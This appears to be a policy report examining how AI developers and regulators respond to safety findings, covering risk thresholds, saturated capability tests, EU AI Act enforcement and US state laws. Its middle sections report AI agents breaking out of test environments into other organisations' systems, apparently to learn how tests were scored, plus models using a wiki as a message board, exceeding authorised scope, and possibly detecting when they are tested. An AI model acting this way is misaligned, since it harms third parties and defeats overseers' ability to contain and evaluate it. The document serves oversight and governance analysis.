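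Outside review has been more useful when the reviewer judged the argument itself. In May, METR examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A regulator that recorded only the final rating would have missed this disagreement over the report's evidence.

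Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber ability, yet that ability led to some of the company's most visible restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive work. *Section 1*, a published summary of that model's system card, attributes the restriction to the model's hacking skills and not to the policy. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber risks out of the main dangers it assesses. Managers filled the gap sensibly in these cases, but the policy would also have allowed them to release Mythos Preview to everyone.

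Even where a threshold applied, the safeguard it required did not always work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters and revised its past assessment of the risk from known weapons. Anthropic had made the right classification and listed the right response, but a capability threshold does not check whether the response works, so addressing this problem required a finding about the developer's conduct.

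### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious findings of 2026 concerned containment, the measures that keep a model being tested out of other people's systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

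OpenAI's thresholds were little help in responding to this, because the problem was its own conduct in testing capable models without enough protection. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had concentrated on models in use internally and on its leading training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time, which it had not applied to this work, and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

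On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar problems. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cyber incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The company also said it had no plan to release a stronger internal model, "Model 2", but was not slowing development broadly. Its policy prescribes no action when a risk moves from "very low" to "low", so the new rating did not determine its release or development plans.

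Both companies still took strong measures. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| Date | Response | Reason | Did a capability threshold call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | No |
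| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks | The break-in and the need for safer research systems | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls | It could not rule out Critical | Yes, because OpenAI treated doubt as enough |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, then restarted it | New safety and security requirements | Only in part |
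| Reported 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks | Its own containment failures | No |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused its remaining training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Further containment failures | No |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Possibly |

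The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, but the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed it to an incident in a training run on 20 September. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The shelved release is the hardest of these decisions to classify. Reuters reported it, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, so the public has no full account of OpenAI's reasons. A successor to Astra would probably also be rated Critical, and OpenAI says that safeguards at that level must contain harmful actions the model takes on its own, so a strict reading of the framework could have blocked the release. But managers may equally have decided that they couldn't release a model that ignored its limits after a summer of break-ins.

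This case also shows that one model's behaviour may be a poor guide to the next one's. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. It had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that used bait to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Less than a month later, OpenAI had a newer version it would not release. A clean result on such a test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limits of its own assessment.

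On the whole, this record favours discretionary judgement. Managers acted within days or weeks, accepted expensive delays, and in nearly every case went further than their thresholds required. This is only weak evidence against the worry that a company will always go easy on itself once it has spent the money, because outsiders see only the incidents that developers disclose or victims notice. In the most serious case, the victim went public first, and the attention meant that a mild response would also have hurt the company. The managers who responded had also approved the tests that went wrong.

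A developer's decision to restart training deserves more suspicion than its decision to pause. OpenAI both wrote the requirements for resuming its large training run and decided that it had met them, whereas NRC inspectors decide whether a nuclear reactor has met its restart requirements. A developer gets credit for caution as soon as it announces a pause, and the commercial pressure to end the pause then grows every week.

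After the break-in, OpenAI adopted something close to a fixed rule for conduct. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a small presumptive matrix that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It suits fast-moving agents much better than a review every few months.

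### When the test gives out before the threshold does

A threshold can fail in two ways as models improve. It can stop marking the danger it was meant to mark, which a regulator can fix by rewriting the table. Or it can still be in the right place, but the available tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed it. Rewriting the table won't fix that, because the fault is in how the model is rated.

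OpenAI's High level shows signs of the first fault. It was a useful distinction when only one model had reached it, but it distinguishes very little once the company plans as though every new model will. The safeguards attached to the levels were also out of date. OpenAI conceded in August that it needed to go beyond its current framework because the dangers had spread from released products to training and testing. The definition of Critical, however, still described something plainly dangerous when Astra reached it.

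The second fault is now common. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that could not be reconciled, and described them as not robust. If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" could come from a model far below the threshold or from one at 80 hours.

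Harder tests help for a while. In mid-2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, a new set of tasks four times as long as the old ones would stay useful for about eight months. Designing the tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them, so that METR can measure how long they take, could easily use up much of that time.

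Scores on other demanding tests have risen just as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The same model would therefore have crossed an 80% threshold with OpenAI's methods but not with the standard software.

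Anthropic has the same difficulty with automated research, where its best task-based tests have reached their ceiling. The blogger who reviewed its August report thought the "low" rating for this risk carried noticeably less conviction as a result. Mowshowitz complained more bluntly in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That is a bit unfair, because Anthropic also looks at how fast its own development is going, which test ceilings don't affect. But it then has to work out how much of that speed is due to AI, and careful people can easily disagree about that.

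The two faults are easy to confuse, especially when a developer changes a threshold and its tests at around the same time. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and new weapons between its first two Risk Reports. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, notes that Anthropic called the weapons change a clarification, and it may well be one. But readers who compare ratings from before and after the change can't tell whether the models or the threshold changed, unless Anthropic rates at least one model under both versions.

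### What precaution solves and what it costs

Developers respond to weak tests with precautionary designation, which means they apply a threshold's safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has reached it. The argument for this is strong, because proof of a dangerous ability tends to arrive late, when the model may already be in wide use. Safeguards take weeks or months to build, so a developer that waits for certainty will have a dangerous model and nothing ready to control it. Astra is the best example, since OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August and by its own account had the proof by 1 September. If the concern turns out to be unfounded, the developer can relax the safeguards.

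Precaution also reduces the harm done when a model gets a perfect score on a test. That score can't show how far the model has passed a threshold, but it creates enough doubt for the precautionary rule to apply.

The burden of these safeguards falls first on legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Some of these users are defenders who need the same skills as attackers to find and repair flaws. Anthropic deliberately kept a wider safety margin on Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce false alarms.

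When misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor stops mostly legitimate tasks. Suppose 100 tasks in a million are attacks, and the monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will stop 95 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate tasks. Stopping that many legitimate tasks may be justified if one of the attacks could shut down a hospital network, but may not be if the attacks are minor frauds.

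Monitoring also burdens developers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. That burden gives a company with a rival close behind an ongoing reason to decide that a doubt has been resolved.

Precaution also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how much doubt is enough. OpenAI's canary scores made that fairly clear for High, but the company published no equivalent scores for Critical when it announced its doubts about Astra. Anthropic had doubts about CB-2 but did not treat its models as having reached that threshold. Precaution also works best at the lower levels, where the response is a filter or an identity check that a company can tolerate for months. Admitting doubt matters most at Critical, but doing so can mean halting development, so the developer also has the most to lose from it.

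## How AI laws scale responses, and the first enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, a public authority has been able to overrule a developer that settles such doubts in its own favour. On that date the European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, and the federal government has blocked at least two models directly.

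### The European ladder

The Act gives the Commission a graduated response with five main steps:

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A need to assess whether the provider complies | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation | Consultation of the AI Board, and either inadequate answers or a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, with access as deep as its source code |
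| Mitigation | An evaluation that raised serious concern about a systemic risk | Request measures to reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A view that the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Limit or end the model's availability |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent infringement, and a hearing for the provider | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

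The AI Board represents the member states. A systemic risk is, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The Act mostly fixes procedure and leaves the choice of response almost entirely to the European Commission's discretion. *Article 91* requires each information request to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. Under *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists can formally warn that a model poses a concrete risk, but the Commission "may" then use its powers and doesn't have to. No rule sets which response a finding of a given significance requires, how lesser findings add up, or when the Commission must move to a stronger response.

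The written conditions also don't get stricter as the responses get more severe. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation, but strangely it doesn't require one before a recall, which is a more severe step. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a response to noncompliance or serious systemic risk. The Commission will presumably use them that way, and a court would probably reject a recall over a trivial fault.

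There is another gap at the lower end of the scale. Without an evaluation, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the articles on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. After a safety lapse, officials who want to do more than ask questions therefore seem to have to test the model, restrict it or start working towards a fine. This resembles Ball and Gao's ban on the easy default response, though the law's drafters may have overlooked the problem.

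The fine is discretionary below its cap. The maximum is €600 million for a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with less than €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made. But it gives them no starting figure, whereas staff at California's water boards calculate each penalty by a written method. The maximum is the same for a misleading answer as for a failure to control a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't rise for repeat offenders. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

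A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This may fix a problem much sooner than a contested case would, but it gives the provider a reason to offer the least that officials will accept.

### What the Code of Practice and the procedural rules add

The closest thing to a fixed matrix in the EU system is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Providers may sign it or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Act tells providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". For signatories, the Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

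| Incident | First report due after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Providers have more time to report a death than a breach, presumably because a breach can spread while people investigate it. The table sets reporting deadlines but not the Commission's response. The Code also leaves providers to define their own levels of systemic risk and decide which are acceptable, so a safety framework is part of legal compliance, but its thresholds can differ between developers.

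The European Commission's procedural rules make its discretion easier to use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, the machines it runs on and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which is sensible because a developer that could see the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

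The same rules contain the fastest step in the system. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings or finishes an evaluation. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears to exist on first examination. This leaves a gap if a model turns out to be very dangerous although its developer followed every rule. Without an apparent infringement, the Commission can't order interim measures and would have to rely on its power to request a restriction or recall.

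A fine takes longer. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, and its lawyers can inspect the file. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer therefore can't escape a fine by retiring the model, although retiring it would weaken many slower forms of escalation.

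The Commission can also reopen a closed case when the systemic risk from the model changes significantly, when agreed measures don't work, or when it learns that the provider gave it incomplete information.

### Four months of questions

The Commission received its first serious findings before its enforcement powers took effect. Two days before enforcement began, Foo (2026) of Reuters reported that, according to officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' break-ins before making the incidents public. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

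The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably wrong, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. In one set, the AI Office asked developers how they protect their models against theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

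Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety questions to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. This is the lower half of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which firms that talk to the regulator get persuasion and the others get formal demands. This approach saves effort, but it made the response depend on a provider's relationship with the office as well as on what the provider had done. The Commission didn't publish the list of recipients.

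On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The pyramid depends on such threats, and this one took no staff time. But the only formal step the Commission had announced by then was the lowest one, so developers had little reason to expect the highest one soon.

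By mid-October the Commission had formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was pressing the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, which said the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

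On 6 November, the Commission asked more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

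The latest report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, relies on unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall.

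The November questions came 16 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In that time OpenAI released Astra and shelved its successor, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The NRC's 255-day target is more than twice as long, but that is its target for reaching a final rating. After 16 weeks the Commission was still counting the incidents. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which had no enforcement powers for the first two and a half weeks and was using them for the first time.

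A bigger obstacle than slowness may be that officials didn't know what had happened. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had also learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In those cases, a reporting deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident doesn't help. The NRC had the same difficulty at Davis-Besse.

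When a provider does report, the timing matters. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. According to Cornelißen, another outlet had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the law's standard.

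### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission also has to decide whether the incidents count as findings, because the Act has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way.

Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This seems the better reading for the most capable models, because Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from development as well as from release or use. But no court has ruled on it, and either company would have good reason to contest a fine on this ground. Timing might also limit the Act. PPC Land reported, when the procedural rules were still in draft, that full enforcement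 for models on the market before August 2025 would start only in August 2027.

The lack of mandatory steps matters more under political pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension. Every step in the Act is optional, so a foreign government can lobby against each one separately. US bank regulators found that a legal deadline for closing failing banks helped state officials resist this kind of pressure. A rule requiring an evaluation within, say, 30 days of certain incidents would give the Commission similar protection.

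The office could also respond too harshly, since it can threaten a recall without meeting a detailed standard. So far it has been cautious. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, politicians and researchers ask the office to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### State laws: fixed caps and developers' own promises

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists three states with laws on safety frameworks. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has since passed SB 315. ARI's main criticism is that such laws require developers to publish a framework but don't guarantee that it is adequate.

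California and New York put a firm limit on the amount at stake:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Repeat violations | The same maximum each time | Up to $3 million |
| Who brings the case | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
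| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The New York figures are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the law in December 2025. SB 53 makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation but doesn't define a scale. Neither state uses a penalty matrix, because the attorney general decides whether to sue and the amount is settled in court. New York's higher maximum for repeat violations is a simple form of escalation. Blundell and colleagues' results suggest that escalation can work well, but the increase in their study was much steeper. Fines averaged about 200 times more for high priority violators than for complying plants, while New York's maximum only triples.

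The caps are very low for this industry. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safeguard that would take two more weeks to build, and the new model would bring in $100 million a week. Waiting would cost the developer about $200 million in sales, while releasing the model without the safeguard would risk a $1 million penalty. Even if the attorney general counted 20 separate violations, the penalties would total at most $20 million, a tenth of the lost sales. The developer might still wait because a lawsuit would damage its reputation and a release without the safeguard might hurt someone, but the penalty adds little to those reasons.

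Under SB 53, a developer can violate the law by failing to follow its own framework, so a public official can enforce promises that the company wrote for itself. In the invented case of the open package server, if the framework promised isolation, the developer could be liable either for breaking the framework or for making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

This also gives developers a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can easily check whether a developer kept a promise such as "we will stop training if the model crosses this threshold", so it is safer to promise only that "we will consider appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to break. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its general pledge to stop with narrower commitments. It gave other reasons, and no public evidence links the change to the law, but a cautious lawyer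 might well have recommended it.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A developer might therefore not have to report that its agents broke into another company's servers if nobody was injured. The Code of Practice, by contrast, lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

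SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an independent audit. State officials therefore depend heavily on incident reports and whistleblowers to learn whether a developer has followed its framework. California can punish a developer for a false promise after the event, but SB 53 alone gives the state no power to restrict or recall a model, or to stop the next test.

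### Blocking a release without a published standard

American federal officials have acted much faster and explained less. Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By 15 June the German site KIberblick, for which Cornelißen writes, was reporting on a US block on both models. By 14 July the government had decided to drop restrictions on Anthropic's products, according to White, a reporter for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

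The block therefore arrived within about a week and lasted at most about five weeks. None of the regulators with a written procedure has matched that speed. The block also had effects outside the United States. White reports that a European Parliament committee questioned Anthropic about American control over access to leading models and its implications for Europe's technological independence.

ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This would be close to pure discretion, with even fewer limits than an HSE inspector has. ARI wants Congress to replace the current practice with ARI's own scheme, so it has an interest in making that practice look arbitrary. The block on two Anthropic models shows that the government can intervene, but one episode isn't enough to show that it does so regularly.

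Officials may have had good reasons for the block, and presumably for lifting it, including some they couldn't safely publish. If a model could help attackers find flaws in a power grid, publishing exactly what it can do might itself be dangerous. But developers can't prepare for an unpublished standard. They can only consult officials early and hope the answer doesn't change, which favours companies with good political contacts.

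A government can keep technical evidence secret and still publish what kind of danger justifies a block, which official decides, and what the developer must do to end the block. The NRC withheld its memorandum on Oconee, but the matrix it departed from is public.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves, and the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

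The accord thus deals with producing findings and attaches no legal consequence to them. It could still be useful alongside the state laws. If an outside auditor discovers that a developer has misdescribed its tests, that finding is what California's attorney general would need to sue. But the attorney general has to learn about it, and a company that pays for an audit and controls who reads the result may keep it private.

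### The six tests applied

The table compares the arrangements on the six criteria used for the NRC and HSE. Several entries are provisional because no regulator has yet imposed a final penalty under these laws.

| Test | EU AI Act | California and New York | Federal block | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Good range of responses, but little guidance on choosing among them | Money only, with caps too low for large developers | A severe step with no published scale below it | No set response |
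| Consistency | Depends on officials until precedents build up | One cap for all, but severity is undefined | Outsiders can't compare cases | Depends on each company and its auditor |
| Speed | Months in practice; interim measures could be much faster | Fast reports, slow lawsuits | About a week | No penalty to wait for |
| Resistance to gaming | Fines for misleading answers, but providers can bargain over commitments | Rewards vague promises | Favours private lobbying | Companies can sign and change little |
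| Accountability | Written decisions and court review, but confidential requests | Lawsuits in open court | Weak, if the criteria are unpublished | Weak, with no legal remedy |
| Fit with fast change | Broad wording, and closed cases can reopen | Frameworks can change, but the caps are written into statute | Can respond to anything | Leaves changes to the companies |

In the first three columns, faster responses are less accountable, but the EU's interim measures could offer both speed and accountability. They would let the Commission stop a model before finishing its investigation, based on an apparent breach of a published law. If the Commission used them within a week of a serious incident, it would act about as fast as the Americans did in June and would have to justify its decision far better. It has never tried this, and a new office may hesitate to start with one of its harshest powers.

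California's caps protect developers well against an overzealous attorney general, but the law sets no minimum response, so a lenient one can do nothing. The EU Act also sets no minimum, and its ceiling is much higher. In the delegation models, only a minimum response corrects leniency. Four months of questions are weak evidence about the Commission's tendencies, but they suggest leniency or caution more than harshness, and the Act guards mainly against harshness.

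The two pending EU cases offer an early check on whether the Commission is consistent. Both companies failed to contain models they were testing, in the same summer and under the same law, but OpenAI's agents had one known victim in July and Anthropic's models had three. If the Commission opens proceedings against both and publishes its reasons, outsiders can see whether it gives more weight to the number of victims, the cause of the failure or how quickly each developer reported it. Those reasons will be even more necessary if it settles with one company through private dialogue and fines the other.

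## Proposals for AI regulators, tried on three findings

The Commission will have to choose its response to OpenAI and Anthropic with almost no written guidance on which response fits which finding. Researchers, an advocacy group and OpenAI have proposed ways for a regulator to work, mostly for the United States. They disagree about how much a law should settle in advance and who has to wait while experts argue over whether a model is safe.

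### Standing supervisors with wide powers

Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) would give officials the most discretion. It proposes treating the leading AI companies much as US regulators treat the largest banks. Supervisors would have a right to almost any information, decide for themselves what to ask for, and be able to block, delay, change or reverse the release of a model.

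Others who have built on this proposal argue that companies can game fixed reports by improving the figures they know the regulator will read and little else. AI also has no agreed measure of danger comparable to a reactor's core damage frequency, so a detailed rulebook would rest on guesses. And a company's risks can change between scheduled inspections, especially if it uses its newest models internally before release.

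Supervisors would read frequent reports and automated data feeds, meet managers regularly, and occasionally examine one subject in depth, such as by trying to reproduce a surprising safety test result. This takes a lot of people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people. A government could easily afford that many but might struggle to find them.

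Capture is the main danger, because supervisors would spend years with the same people and keep most of what they learned confidential. To counter it, Wills proposes moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and giving more than one agency overlapping powers. He also suggests outside reviews of supervisors' work, a designated devil's advocate, and more examinations of a single issue across several companies.

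The cross-company examinations look the most useful for AI, since they would also show whether supervisors treat the same problem alike at different companies. The job restrictions are harder to apply because five years is a very long posting in this industry, and a long ban on working for developers would deter many of the specialists a regulator needs.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a serious problem for this proposal. The bank's supervisors had good access and found weaknesses, but still didn't get them fixed in time. Access helps officials find out about a problem, but they also need a reason to act on it.

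### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles and make them more specific as safety practice matures. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require tests for dangerous abilities under a set protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper favours starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to invent safeguards. Meanwhile, it says, regulators should closely watch how developers apply the principles and urgently build their own expertise.

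This makes sense for developers' duties, but it doesn't determine how a regulator should respond when a developer breaks one. A law could impose a broad duty to contain models under test and still require the developer to stop those tests after any failure. It could also set a detailed containment standard and let officials decide how to respond to a breach. A regulator can therefore write a response table before safety practice settles.

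Experience in other industries doesn't clearly favour either detailed or flexible standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) compared seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards. Detailed standards were more consistent and easier to enforce, but too rigid for unusual sites. Flexible standards suited varied sites better, but only worked if the regulator could review each company's plans. The paper found no single best design, and there was too little public security data to show which approach protected best.

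Their evidence on checking and staffing is firmer. When the US health department began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves, it found widespread noncompliance. A 2019 audit of defence contractors that had vouched for their own cybersecurity found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. From 2010 to 2023 the health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% while complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. An AI regulator with a well-designed matrix could fail in all the same ways.

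Mitch and colleagues also sketch a regime for AI security that comes fairly close to a fixed matrix. After a violation, the regulator gives the developer a correction plan, with deadlines of perhaps 90 days for moderate problems and 30 for critical ones. If the developer doesn't carry it out, fines follow:

| Violation | Example | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
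| Significant | Repeated failure to apply core security controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Wilful negligence | From $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day |

The largest fine for a significant violation is 20 times the smallest, so officials would still largely decide the amount. A cap on total fines, for example 2% of annual revenue, would protect smaller firms.

### Incidents, audits and limits

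Several proposals concern the steps before a regulator chooses its response. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, addresses which events developers should report. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a safety case arguing that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency would coordinate containment if necessary and investigate the cause. It could then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

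Engineers could apply this definition faster than one based on whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. But Ortega acknowledges that it rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. One remedy he suggests is for the agency to review the argument before release and insist on certain broad claims.

A regulator also has to know how far to trust a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months, interview staff and look at the company more widely. The third involves years of continuous access, and the fourth would rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all leading developers meet the first level and that the most advanced soon meet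 the second. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

They also warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days, for example if a developer connects a new tool or loosens a filter without changing the model. They want each audit conclusion to include a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) addresses where to set the limit. It compares a model's effect with a suitable baseline, such as what the same person could do without the model. Because risk estimates are so uncertain, it recommends setting limits with a margin of safety, and it prefers "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones after a disaster. A wide margin will restrict some harmless models, so its size is partly a political choice.

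### Who waits during a dispute

ARI and OpenAI propose nearly opposite responses when nobody can agree whether a model is safe enough. Under ARI's plan, if there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer stops further development or release until someone resolves it. In an emergency, a senior official could halt a developer's work at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

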